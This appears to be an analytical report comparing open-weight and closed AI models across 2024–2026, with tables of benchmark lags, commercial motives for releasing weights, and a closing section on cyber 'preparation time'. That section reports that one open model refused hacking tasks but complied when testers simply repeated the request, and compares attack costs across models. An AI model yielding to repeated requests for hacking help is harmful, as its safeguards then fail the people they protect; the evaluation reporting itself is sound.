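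- On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code, Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The test has 132 tasks, so the lead is about half a task. Artificial Analysis ran the same test in its own agent program and measured 28% for DeepSeek's model.
- On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mistral reports 41%, one point ahead of GLM-5.3. In Amazon's runs, Large 4 scored 30.1% and GLM-5.3 36.9%.
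- Mistral compared Large 4 with K3, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights of K3.1 Pro.

A Western open model's lag behind Chinese open models is measured the same way as the lag behind closed models. It is counted from the first Chinese open model that scored at least as high.

| Western model | Released | Index and score | First Chinese open model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
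| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | Epoch AI, 140.79 | DeepSeek-R1, May update (142.19), 28 May 2025 | 69 days |
| Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Progress Index, 323 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (337), 4 November 2026 | 27 days |

The gpt-oss figure is sensitive to small changes in score. The model scored only 0.93 points more than the original R1, and its plausible scores range from 135 to 148. If it had scored one point lower, the lag would have been 197 days.

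The Ergo figure assumes that no Chinese open model reached 323 before K3.1 Pro. K3 did not, because Raschka's dates put it level with GPT-5.5, which must have scored below 323 or Ergo's lag would be measured from April. GLM-5.3 probably did not either, because Ergo beat it on 11 of Amazon's 12 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is less certain because Amazon did not include it.

The 27-day lag and Raschka's three months measure different things. A Chinese model as good as Ergo could be downloaded 27 days before Ergo. Raschka's three months are the 84 days that closed developers needed to get from Ergo's level to K3.1 Pro's. American open developers reached Ergo's level only on 1 December, when Amazon released it, and nobody knows yet how long they will need to reach K3.1 Pro's.

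### Why the best American models stay closed

The best-supported explanation is that companies open their weights when they earn their money from something else. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, and customers pay a lot for the best ones. Running Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort costs about $10 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. If Anthropic published the weights, other companies could sell the same model for little more than the cost of running it.

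The Western companies that publish strong models mostly have other products to sell. Nvidia sells chips. Amazon sells computing, and *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that it offers Ergo through its cloud service and, in a limited preview, on its own chips at more than five times the usual speed. Mozilla's survey of developers suggests why customers buy hosting. Open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than the models' ability. Mistral sells independence from American suppliers. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) says the company offered Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

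OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, was also well behind what the company was selling. It scored about nine points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, and two points below o1, which customers had been using since December 2024.

Chinese developers sell access too, so something else must explain their openness. The usual explanation is that they want adoption abroad, where many customers will not send data to a Chinese company but will run a Chinese model themselves or buy it from a local host. The OpenRouter figures show that this has worked, but not that it was the motive.

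A shortage of computing power also favors releasing a model's weights, because a developer that can't serve all its customers loses less by letting others serve the model. DeepSeek has admitted to such a shortage, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions days after it launched K3. But computing power does not explain why American open models are weaker than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for gpt-oss-120b and 4.8 × 10²⁴ for the July version of Qwen3, which is the better model. OpenAI had far more computing power available, since Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 13 times as high, but it chose to use little of it on the model it gave away.

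Mistral may be the only Western developer that was limited by computing power. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 4,000 Nvidia chips in about two months. That is roughly 5.8 million chip-hours, about twice what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024, and Mistral's chips were newer.

Price explains why customers choose open models better than it explains why developers release them. Mozilla found that in September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. But a developer that can't offer the best model has to compete on price and on the control it gives customers over the model. On this view, a developer opens its weights because it is behind, and would stop once it caught up. Several recent decisions in China fit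 that prediction, though they have other explanations too.

State policy is the explanation with the least direct evidence. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 two days after its launch, which shows official approval but not that officials asked for the weights to be released. Alibaba kept some of its best models closed, which is evidence against a general requirement to open them. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but declined to impose one, so American companies have kept their models closed without a law forcing them to.

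### Signs of change in both directions

Alibaba is the clearest example of a company withholding weights. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from 31 March 2026, as available only through an API. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.08, higher than any open model at the time. If Alibaba had published the weights, it would have held the open record for a week, until GLM-5.1 was released. But in July 2026 it announced Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised open weights.

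Moonshot still releases its best model but attaches more conditions each time. Kimi K2's licence, from July 2025, only required companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). K3's licence required large companies that sell access to AI models to sign a separate agreement. K3.1 Pro has its own licence, according to its download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). DeepSeek raised its price for output text by between 2.3 and 4.6 times on 16 August 2026, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. Developers that only wanted adoption would have little reason to add licence conditions or raise prices.

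Safety has become another reason for developers to delay open weights or limit what their models can do. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the safeguards. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. Z.ai had delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work in August, and Mistral spent the three weeks before it released Large 4 testing the model with developers, security specialists and governments. If this becomes normal, open models will fall further behind in cybersecurity than in other fields, partly because their developers choose to limit them.

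American companies have meanwhile returned to open weights. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, when it scored 155.11 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the best open model in the first half of that month. On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, and called it the most capable American open-weight model to date (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The model is Muse Spark 1.2 with its weights released, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Amazon followed with Ergo, and Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models, according to its filings.

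Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, however, that Meta is keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Meta now publishes one model and sells a better one, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Muse Wonder led every model that Artificial Analysis tested in October on GDP.pdf, one of the index's three tests of office work. Muse Spark Open scored 5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Amazon's runs.

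## Whether the lag shrank between 2024 and 2026

Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but only a little over four months to match o1-preview. The lag therefore shrank in 2024. The trend since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 is less clear, because some published trends show the lag growing, while others show it shrinking or holding steady. They disagree mostly because they start at different dates and use different tests. The method of counting the lag matters less, but it can also change whether the lag appears to grow or shrink.

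### The published trends

| Source | What it covers | Period | How it counts | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | December 2024 to June 2026 | Release-day lag | 9.8 months, then 2 to 3.5 | Down |
| Dborin | The same index | Summer 2024 to June 2026 | Straight line fitted to the backward-looking lag | Zero on 3 December 2026 | Down |
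| Dborin | Average of 18 Artificial Analysis measures | The same | Backward-looking lag, by month | Just under 5 months | Flat |
| Cloutier and colleagues | A new set of benchmarks for each era | 2023 to 2026 | Wait to match an era's first closed model | 8.5 months, then 4.8 or 6 | Down |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | May 2024 to December 2026 | Release-day lag | 71, 130, 95 and 64 days | Unclear |
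| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 to October 2025, then January to May 2026 | Average over capability levels, then over days | 3.5 months, then 4 | Slightly up |
| The 17-benchmark study | Public and private benchmarks | 2023 to May 2026 | Wait at each score threshold | Shortest at R1, then 4–6 months (public) and 8–10 (private) | Up since R1 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 2025 to mid-2026 | Closest earlier closed model | 6–10 months, then 4–7 | Down |
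| CAISI | 16 benchmarks in five domains | Up to April 2026 | Distance between American and Chinese trend lines | Roughly 8 months | Steady |

CAISI's eight months is a gap between countries, and it is close to the long-run average. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. That is about twice the average lag of open models behind closed ones, partly because an American company, Meta, made the leading open models for much of 2024. CAISI also wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by eight months, which describes a steady lead. Its figure therefore doesn't show that the lag of open models widened from Epoch AI's three or four months.

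### The starting date

The table below applies the release-day rule to Epoch AI's scores for leading open models. The first row uses scores from October 2025, and the others use scores from May 2026.

| Open model | Weights public | First closed model to score at least as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 105 days |
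| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 34 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | 28 May 2025 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 162 days |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 100 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 173 days |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 243 days |
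| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days |

The lag shrinks if the trend starts with GPT-4. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after 14 months. It also rates Llama 3.1 405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model in the summer of 2024, so there was practically no gap for a few weeks.

Measured from R1 onward, the lag grew. It averaged 100 days for the four releases from December 2024 to July 2025 and 200 days for the four from December 2025 to April 2026. A small difference in score can change an individual lag considerably. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.07 points higher, it would have passed GPT-5 and its lag would have been 140 days instead of 243. The average of the last four would still have been 174 days, so the rise doesn't depend on that one score.

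The 17-benchmark study also found that the gap was smallest around R1 and grew afterwards. This adds less support than an independent dataset would, because the study took almost all its data from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results.

Both datasets end in May 2026, before the stronger Chinese releases of the summer. Epoch's preliminary score for Kimi K3 put its lag at 144 days when its weights came out in July, slightly less than Kimi K2.6's. Interconnects expected K3 to be the closest that open models had come to the frontier since R1. The lag had therefore probably stopped growing by the summer of 2026, after increasing since R1.

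Raschka's lag for R1 is much longer, at 130 days, because R1 only reached the level of o1-preview on the Progress Index. On Epoch AI's index, R1 passed o1-preview, and the next closed model up was o1, which was five weeks old. Raschka's lags for the best open models fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the lag for Llama 3.1 405B, six months before R1, was 71 days, about the same as for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

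### The choice of tests

The steep fall in yaroslavvb's chart starts from DeepSeek-V3, which the chart places 9.8 months behind because it ties with Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from March 2024. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scored more than five points higher than Claude 3 Opus, and its lag was 105 days, or 3.4 months. If the chart had started from 3.4 months, it would have shown almost no change by June 2026, when GLM-5.2's lag was also 3.4 months.

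Epoch AI's index probably ranks V3 more accurately, since it includes older benchmarks that could separate the chat models of 2024. The Artificial Analysis index uses tests that are hard for the models of 2026. A model from 2024 solves few of those problems, so a few answers can determine which older model it ties with. yaroslavvb removed one early model, Solar Mini, by hand because the index ranked it above open models that had been stronger at the time.

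The change in the lag depends on the subject of the tests as much as on their difficulty. In Dborin's analysis, the lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while it rose moderately on most of the other measures. The average over all 18 measures stayed flat, since a fall of about 13.5 months on one would cancel out a rise of about 0.8 months on each of the other 17. An index will therefore show open models catching up if it weights programming heavily, but may show them falling further behind if it doesn't.

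A change of tests can also make a narrowing gap widen again. When Artificial Analysis switched to mostly private tests in October 2026, the score gap quadrupled, although no model had changed. A single line joining the old and new scores would show a sudden setback for open models.

Epoch AI's list of findings can likewise give the misleading impression that the lag doubled within a year, because the later figures cover different abilities from the earlier ones. Epoch AI reported lags in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It then reported lags of seven months in furniture assembly in September and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October.

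### A new set of benchmarks for each era

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that no single set of benchmarks can track the lag over several years. Developers design a benchmark to separate the models of its time, train their models until they do well on it, and then move on. Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history into three eras and test each era's models on benchmarks from that era. They set the era's best result to 100, score the other models relative to it, and average the benchmarks with equal weights.

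| Era | Closed model to match | Open model that matched it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 20 months from ChatGPT's launch |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | OpenAI's first reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1, May update | 8.5 months |
| Agents, from 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents, from 2025 | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

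The article concludes that the time to catch up halves with each era. It also reports that the initial score gap fell from 35.8 points in the first era to 12.1 in the second.

The method deals well with the problem that misplaced DeepSeek-V3, but the halving depends on which models the waits are counted from. The 8.5-month wait is counted from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The agent era's wait is 4.8 months counted from Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues say most experts treat as the era's start. It is 6 months, a fall of about 30%, counted from GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests. Counted from the release of the full o1 in December, the first wait was 5.7 months, so 4.8 months would be only a small improvement and 6 months would be none.

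Each era's figure also covers only how long open models took to match that era's first closed model. It therefore leaves out the 286 days (about 9.4 months) they took to pass o3 on Epoch AI's index, which is longer than the 8.5 months for the first reasoning model.

Cloutier and colleagues also answer the objection that the lag looks shorter only because safety testing now delays closed models. They reply that delays are not new, since OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it. They estimate that Anthropic took 114 days to release Fable 5. If that estimate is right, shorter delays would have made the measured lag longer.

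### Counting the lag

The same scores can give different lags, depending on which closed model the count starts from. Raschka starts from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, asks how long ago the model that the open one "finally surpassed" came out. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 was the first open model to pass GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to score at least as high as Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6's lag was therefore 153 days by Raschka's rule and 256 by Lambert's. A chart that mixes the two rules could show the lag changing by more than three months when it hadn't changed.

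The release-day lag also leaves out changes between releases. On Epoch AI's scores, the running lag rose from 100 days on 25 July 2025 to 285 on 26 January 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in between, raised the open record but did not shorten the lag, because it still only matched o3. Kimi K2.5 cut the lag to 173 days when it came out on 27 January. The lag therefore nearly tripled over the six months to 26 January, but grew much less if the period is extended by one day.

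If open records arrive at regular intervals, the running lag averages

release-day lag + half the time between open records.

Open developers set new records on Epoch AI's index about every 105 days between January and December 2025, and about every 47 days from then until April 2026. The more frequent releases should have shortened the average running lag by about a month, which a release-day chart does not show, but this did not offset the longer release-day lags in that period.

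Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, which is too small a change to count as a trend. The earlier analysis averaged the lag over capability levels, while the later one averaged it over days. The earlier estimate's 90% interval, 1.1 to 5.3 months, includes four. The score gap was also nearly unchanged, at 7 points in the first analysis and 8 in the second.

### The line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

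Dborin published the straight-line forecast in June 2026 as a warning about such extrapolations, with the flat average over 18 measures as counter-evidence. Dborin concluded that whether open models seem about to catch up or stay five months behind depends on the measure.

In late July, the line looked plausible because K3's weights had come out 48 days after Claude Fable 5, the first closed model to score as high on the Artificial Analysis index. But on 3 December, Raschka found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

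The comparison is not exact because Dborin used the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of current tests, while Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate of general capability. The Intelligence Index had also changed version since June. It still showed no tie in October, when K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Amazon's Ergo, released two days before the predicted date, scored about 38, according to Lambert.

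One more open release also moves the predicted date by half a year. A line from DeepSeek-V3's 9.8-month lag through DeepSeek V4 Pro's 2.2 months in April 2026 reaches zero in mid-September 2026. A line from the same start through GLM-5.2's 3.4 months in June reaches zero in late March 2027.

A straight line is also the wrong shape for a lag, because it would soon fall below zero, which would mean that open developers were setting the overall record. The halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe would keep shortening the lag without bringing it to zero.

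### The same lag with a larger score gap

If closed models improve at a steady rate, the two measures of distance are linked:

score gap = points that closed models gain per month × lag in months.

If the lag stays at five months while closed models go from improving by one point a month to two, the score gap grows from five points to ten. Open developers still match each level in five months, but the users of their models are further behind the best available performance.

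The score gap can grow while the lag stays the same, as it did around the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was 199 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 and 460 behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier. If Opus 4.6 was the best American model until then, GPT-5.5 more than doubled the gap V4 Pro had to close, and the best American model's odds of solving a task rose from about 3 times V4 Pro's to 14 times. The lag stayed at about eight months because V4 Pro was still level with GPT-5, released in August 2025. The real increase in the gap was probably smaller, since CAISI's table leaves out GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

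The effect can even outweigh a shrinking lag. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports how AISI revised its estimate of progress in cybersecurity. In November 2025, AISI thought that the length of task the leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. If the doubling time is *d* months and the lag is *L*, closed models can handle tasks longer than open ones can by a factor of

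2^(L / d).

The table uses the midpoints of AISI's two lag estimates, 8 months for 2025 and 5.5 for 2026.

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.0 times as long | 3.3 times as long |
| 5.5 months | 1.6 times as long | 2.3 times as long |

With the older lag and doubling time, closed models could complete tasks twice as long as open models could, and with the newer figures, 2.3 times as long. The lag would have shrunk by two and a half months, but open models would have fallen slightly further behind in the length of tasks they could complete. This calculation is rough because the periods covered by the two doubling times partly overlap, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from better data.

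Leading closed models have also come out more often, every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The lag fell from 8.5 months in the first period to between 4.8 and 6 months in the second, but the number of closed releases during the lag rose from about two to about three or four.

### The verdict by type of task

| Type of task | Earlier lag | Latest lag | Did it shrink? |
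|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 14 months at GPT-4's level | 2 to 5 months for the leading open releases since April 2026 | Yes in 2024, no clear trend since R1 |
| Programming, public tests | 15 months | 1 to 2 months | Yes, by a lot |
| Programming, private tests | None published | More than 4 months for GLM-5.2 | Unknown |
| School contest mathematics | 1 to 4 months for R1 | Too close to measure | Yes, but the tests are saturated |
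| Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months | 4 to 7 months | Probably |
| Long autonomous tasks | 3 months for R1 | 7 months for Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | No, it grew in 2025 |
| Unfamiliar problems on private tests | Shortest around R1 | 8 to 10 months, May 2026 | No, it grew |

The lag shrank most in programming, but that result also has the clearest caveat. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 on two public tests, by 6.6 points on DeepSWE and 3.8 on AutomationBench-AA, but trailed it by 26.7 points on tasks that Amazon had kept private. Open developers have caught up on programming tasks that everyone can practise, but no comparable series tracks the lag on tasks that developers can't practise.

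The fall in the cybersecurity lag is better supported, because AISI used a fixed set of 70 short tasks so its results could be compared with those from 2025. The closest closed models stayed the same when AISI gave the models 20 times as many tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. But on AISI's longer exercises the lag was just under seven months, within the earlier range of 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months, based on different tests, does not show a further fall. The Decoder similarly reports that in CAISI's cybersecurity data, American and Chinese models have both improved since early 2025, but the Chinese models have stayed behind throughout.

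The evidence that the lag grew on long tasks comes from three open models that METR tested, and the evidence that it grew on private tests comes from a study that ended before K3 and K3.1 Pro came out. Both trends could have reversed since. K3.1 Pro is well behind the best closed models on the newer private tests in the Artificial Analysis index, but those tests began too recently to show whether the gap is growing.

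## What the lag says about how long a lead lasts

A four-month lag seems to mean that whoever builds the best model has four months before anyone can download its equal. Mozilla's summary of METR's data comes close to this reading: "Closed handles 8-to-12-hour tasks. Open gets there four months later."

1. Open models have reached each level about *N* months after the first closed model on sale did.
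2. So the developer of that closed model had a lead of *N* months.
3. So today's best model will also keep its lead for *N* months.
4. After that, its developer will have lost the advantages of being ahead.

Step 1 is a measurement. Steps 2 to 4 add assumptions, and the releases of 2025 and 2026 contradict all three.

### A match at one level

The release-day lag is measured from a closed model that usually still outscores the new open one. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6's lag is measured from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored almost two points higher, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead over open models had not ended. The table compares how long each of four closed models stayed ahead with the lag of the open model that passed it.

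| Closed model | First open model with a higher score | Days the closed model stayed ahead | Release-day lag of that open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 220 | 100 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 122 | 100 days |
| o3 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 | 173 days |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 | 153 days |

The four closed models stayed ahead of open ones for an average of 221 days, or more than seven months. Each lead lasted longer than the lag a chart of open releases would show.

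Even these figures leave out leads that are still running. On 28 May 2026, the last day of Epoch AI's analysis, no open model in its table had scored as high as Gemini 3 Pro, released 191 days earlier, or GPT-5.2 Pro, released 168 days earlier, so an average of finished leads calculated then would have excluded both. If Kimi K3 was the first open model to pass them, as its preliminary score suggests, those leads lasted 251 and 228 days.

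By the time an open model matches a closed one, the leader has usually released a newer model. For example, five days after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 31 points higher on the Progress Index. An open developer could end a leader's advantage only by matching its newest model before the next one came out. Closed developers now release models so often that several newer ones are usually on sale by the time an open model passes one of them. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has consistently found that the most capable models are closed. In that field, open models have lagged by months, but closed developers as a group have led for three years.

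### Competition between closed developers

A single company's lead can end much sooner than the lag suggests, because another closed developer can overtake it. In Epoch AI's May table, the overall record rose five times between 18 November 2025 and 23 April 2026, or once every 31 days on average. Google held it for 23 days, OpenAI for 70, and Google again for 14. OpenAI took it back on 5 March and still held it on 28 May. Two of the five new records beat the old one by less than a point, so some of these dates may be due to chance.

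Closed developers' leads over each other used to last longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's run at the top of the index, which began in March 2023, as the longest on record. In the past year, Google's and OpenAI's leads over each other have lasted weeks, while their leads over open models have lasted more than seven months.

### Models that the public cannot use

The lag counts only models the public can get, so a closed developer can shorten it by holding a model back. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January but doesn't release it. A competitor starts selling a closed model of the same ability on 1 July, and a third developer publishes an open one on 1 September. The measured lag is two months, although the first company had its model eight months before the open one came out.

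| What the first company does | First closed model on sale at that level | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Sells its model from 1 February | Its own, 1 February | 7 months |
| Sells its model from 1 June | Its own, 1 June | 3 months |
| Never sells its model | The competitor's, 1 July | 2 months |

In all three cases, the open model arrives eight months after the first company had the same ability, and the open developer has worked no faster.

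Similarly, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected users. It first sold a model of that class to the public on 9 June, according to *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026). That model, Claude Fable 5, has filters that block risky requests. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reports that its counterpart without those filters, Claude Mythos 5, went at first only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing.

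The wait that ended when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out therefore depends on which event starts the count.

| Starting event | Date | Days until 4 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sells Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score as high as K3.1 Pro | 1 September | 64 |
| Anthropic sells Fable 5, which K3.1 Pro outscored | 9 June | 148 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | 211 |
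| Anthropic finishes training Mythos | Mid-February (assumed) | About 262 |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5. Cloutier and colleagues assumed the February date when they estimated how long Anthropic had held the model back. If both assumptions hold, the longest wait is four times the release-day lag.

In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert estimates that it takes 6 to 18 months from when a closed developer has a capability in its laboratory until somebody reproduces it in the open. The waits of 211 and 262 days fall near the lower end of that range. GPT-4's lead exceeded the range, at about 21 months from the end of its training to the first open match. Even counted from the end of training, leads have become much shorter since 2023.

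The measured lag leaves out models that companies have not released. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported. Outsiders can read the proofs but can't run the model on a benchmark, so nobody knows how far behind it open models are. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. If an open developer matches Fable 5.2 during the pause, open and closed models will appear level, even if Anthropic has a stronger model in its laboratory.

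Government policy can also shorten the measured lag. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the American system that followed Mythos as close to compulsory approval of frontier models before release. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3 for the White House's 30-day review. If American companies wait 30 days for a review and Chinese ones don't, the measured lag shrinks by up to 30 days.

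In June the American government also restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. Fable 5 led GLM-5.2 by nine points on the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Opus 4.8, the best closed model customers could then buy, led it by only five.

Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too low because closed developers don't always release their best models, "for safety, commercial, or competitive reasons". Open developers hold models back too, but usually only for days or weeks. The exceptions are the Qwen models that Alibaba has kept closed.

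### Leads in revenue

So far, sales have grown while open models caught up, although step 4 of the argument assumes that a developer loses its sales when that happens. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025, when it made its programming tool Claude Code generally available, and August 2026. They also found that the fastest catch-up of any era came in that period, with an open model passing Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

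One reason is that customers choose models on more than benchmark scores. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work. They credit Anthropic's products, such as Claude Code, and add that benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for real work. Closed developers also compete with each other on more than scores. GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on the same tests, but that did not make it better to use.

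Closed developers can also compete on price by running their models at lower effort. A developer quoted in Mowshowitz's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at medium effort were cheaper and smarter than GLM-5.2, which costs less per token but uses many more tokens. Mowshowitz thought this left GLM-5.2 in an awkward position, because other open models do easy work for less and customers with hard work usually want the best model.

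On the other side, Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice as many as OpenAI's API processed at the end of March. This comparison overstates the relative use of open models, because the two dates are months apart and OpenAI sells much of its service through subscriptions. Revenue per token also differs. Anthropic's list price for Fable 5 was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, against $3 and $15 for Kimi K3.

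The past may also be a poor guide to future sales. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, which is surely an exaggeration, but they say GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich. Anthropic's sales have risen despite close competition from open models, but that growth doesn't show how much more the company would have earned without the competition.

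### Preparation time for defenders

As long as only closed models have a dangerous capability, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks, their developers can monitor users, ban offenders and improve the filters. AISI calls the period before open models catch up "preparation time", because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

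Once an open model has the capability, its developer loses that control, and the safeguards that remain can be weak. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, mostly reverse engineering, but accepted them when testers repeated the request a few times.

Attacks also become cheaper. A simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far, but on the tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 always solved, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore make dozens of attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

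Not every defender gets the full preparation time. Mollick found that Fable 5's filters essentially prevent anyone from using it for cybersecurity, so organisations outside Project Glasswing could not use Anthropic's best model to check their own systems. The announcement of Mythos Preview gave them early warning but little else.

AISI's lag of four to seven months, counted from 7 April 2026, suggests that open models would match Mythos Preview's hacking skills between August and November. But AISI warned that the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Those two models far exceeded AISI's earlier trends for the length of tasks that models can complete, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

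If the jump came from a new method, open developers might need longer than usual to discover it. They could follow as soon as they had the computing power if it came mainly from larger models and more training, which they already know work.

In tests since then, open models have come closer to closed models but have not matched them. In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI in July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. Later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so K3's 17 steps made up less than half of the work.

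Even so, the agencies judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. The time to prepare therefore ends at different moments for different targets. It ended for small companies with poor security when Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, but it had not ended for organisations that only a model like Mythos Preview could break into.

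Confusing general ability with hacking ability leads to errors about both. Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that K3 rivalled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on key benchmarks ten weeks later, and took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Moonshot had published no cybersecurity results for K3, so its launch did not confirm or refute Amodei's estimate.

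By October the two had separated further, because Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was then the best open model for cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated that it lagged closed models by six to seven months, which dates back to about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI used the same rule as for its general index, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from just before the jump.

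### Forecasts of an open Mythos

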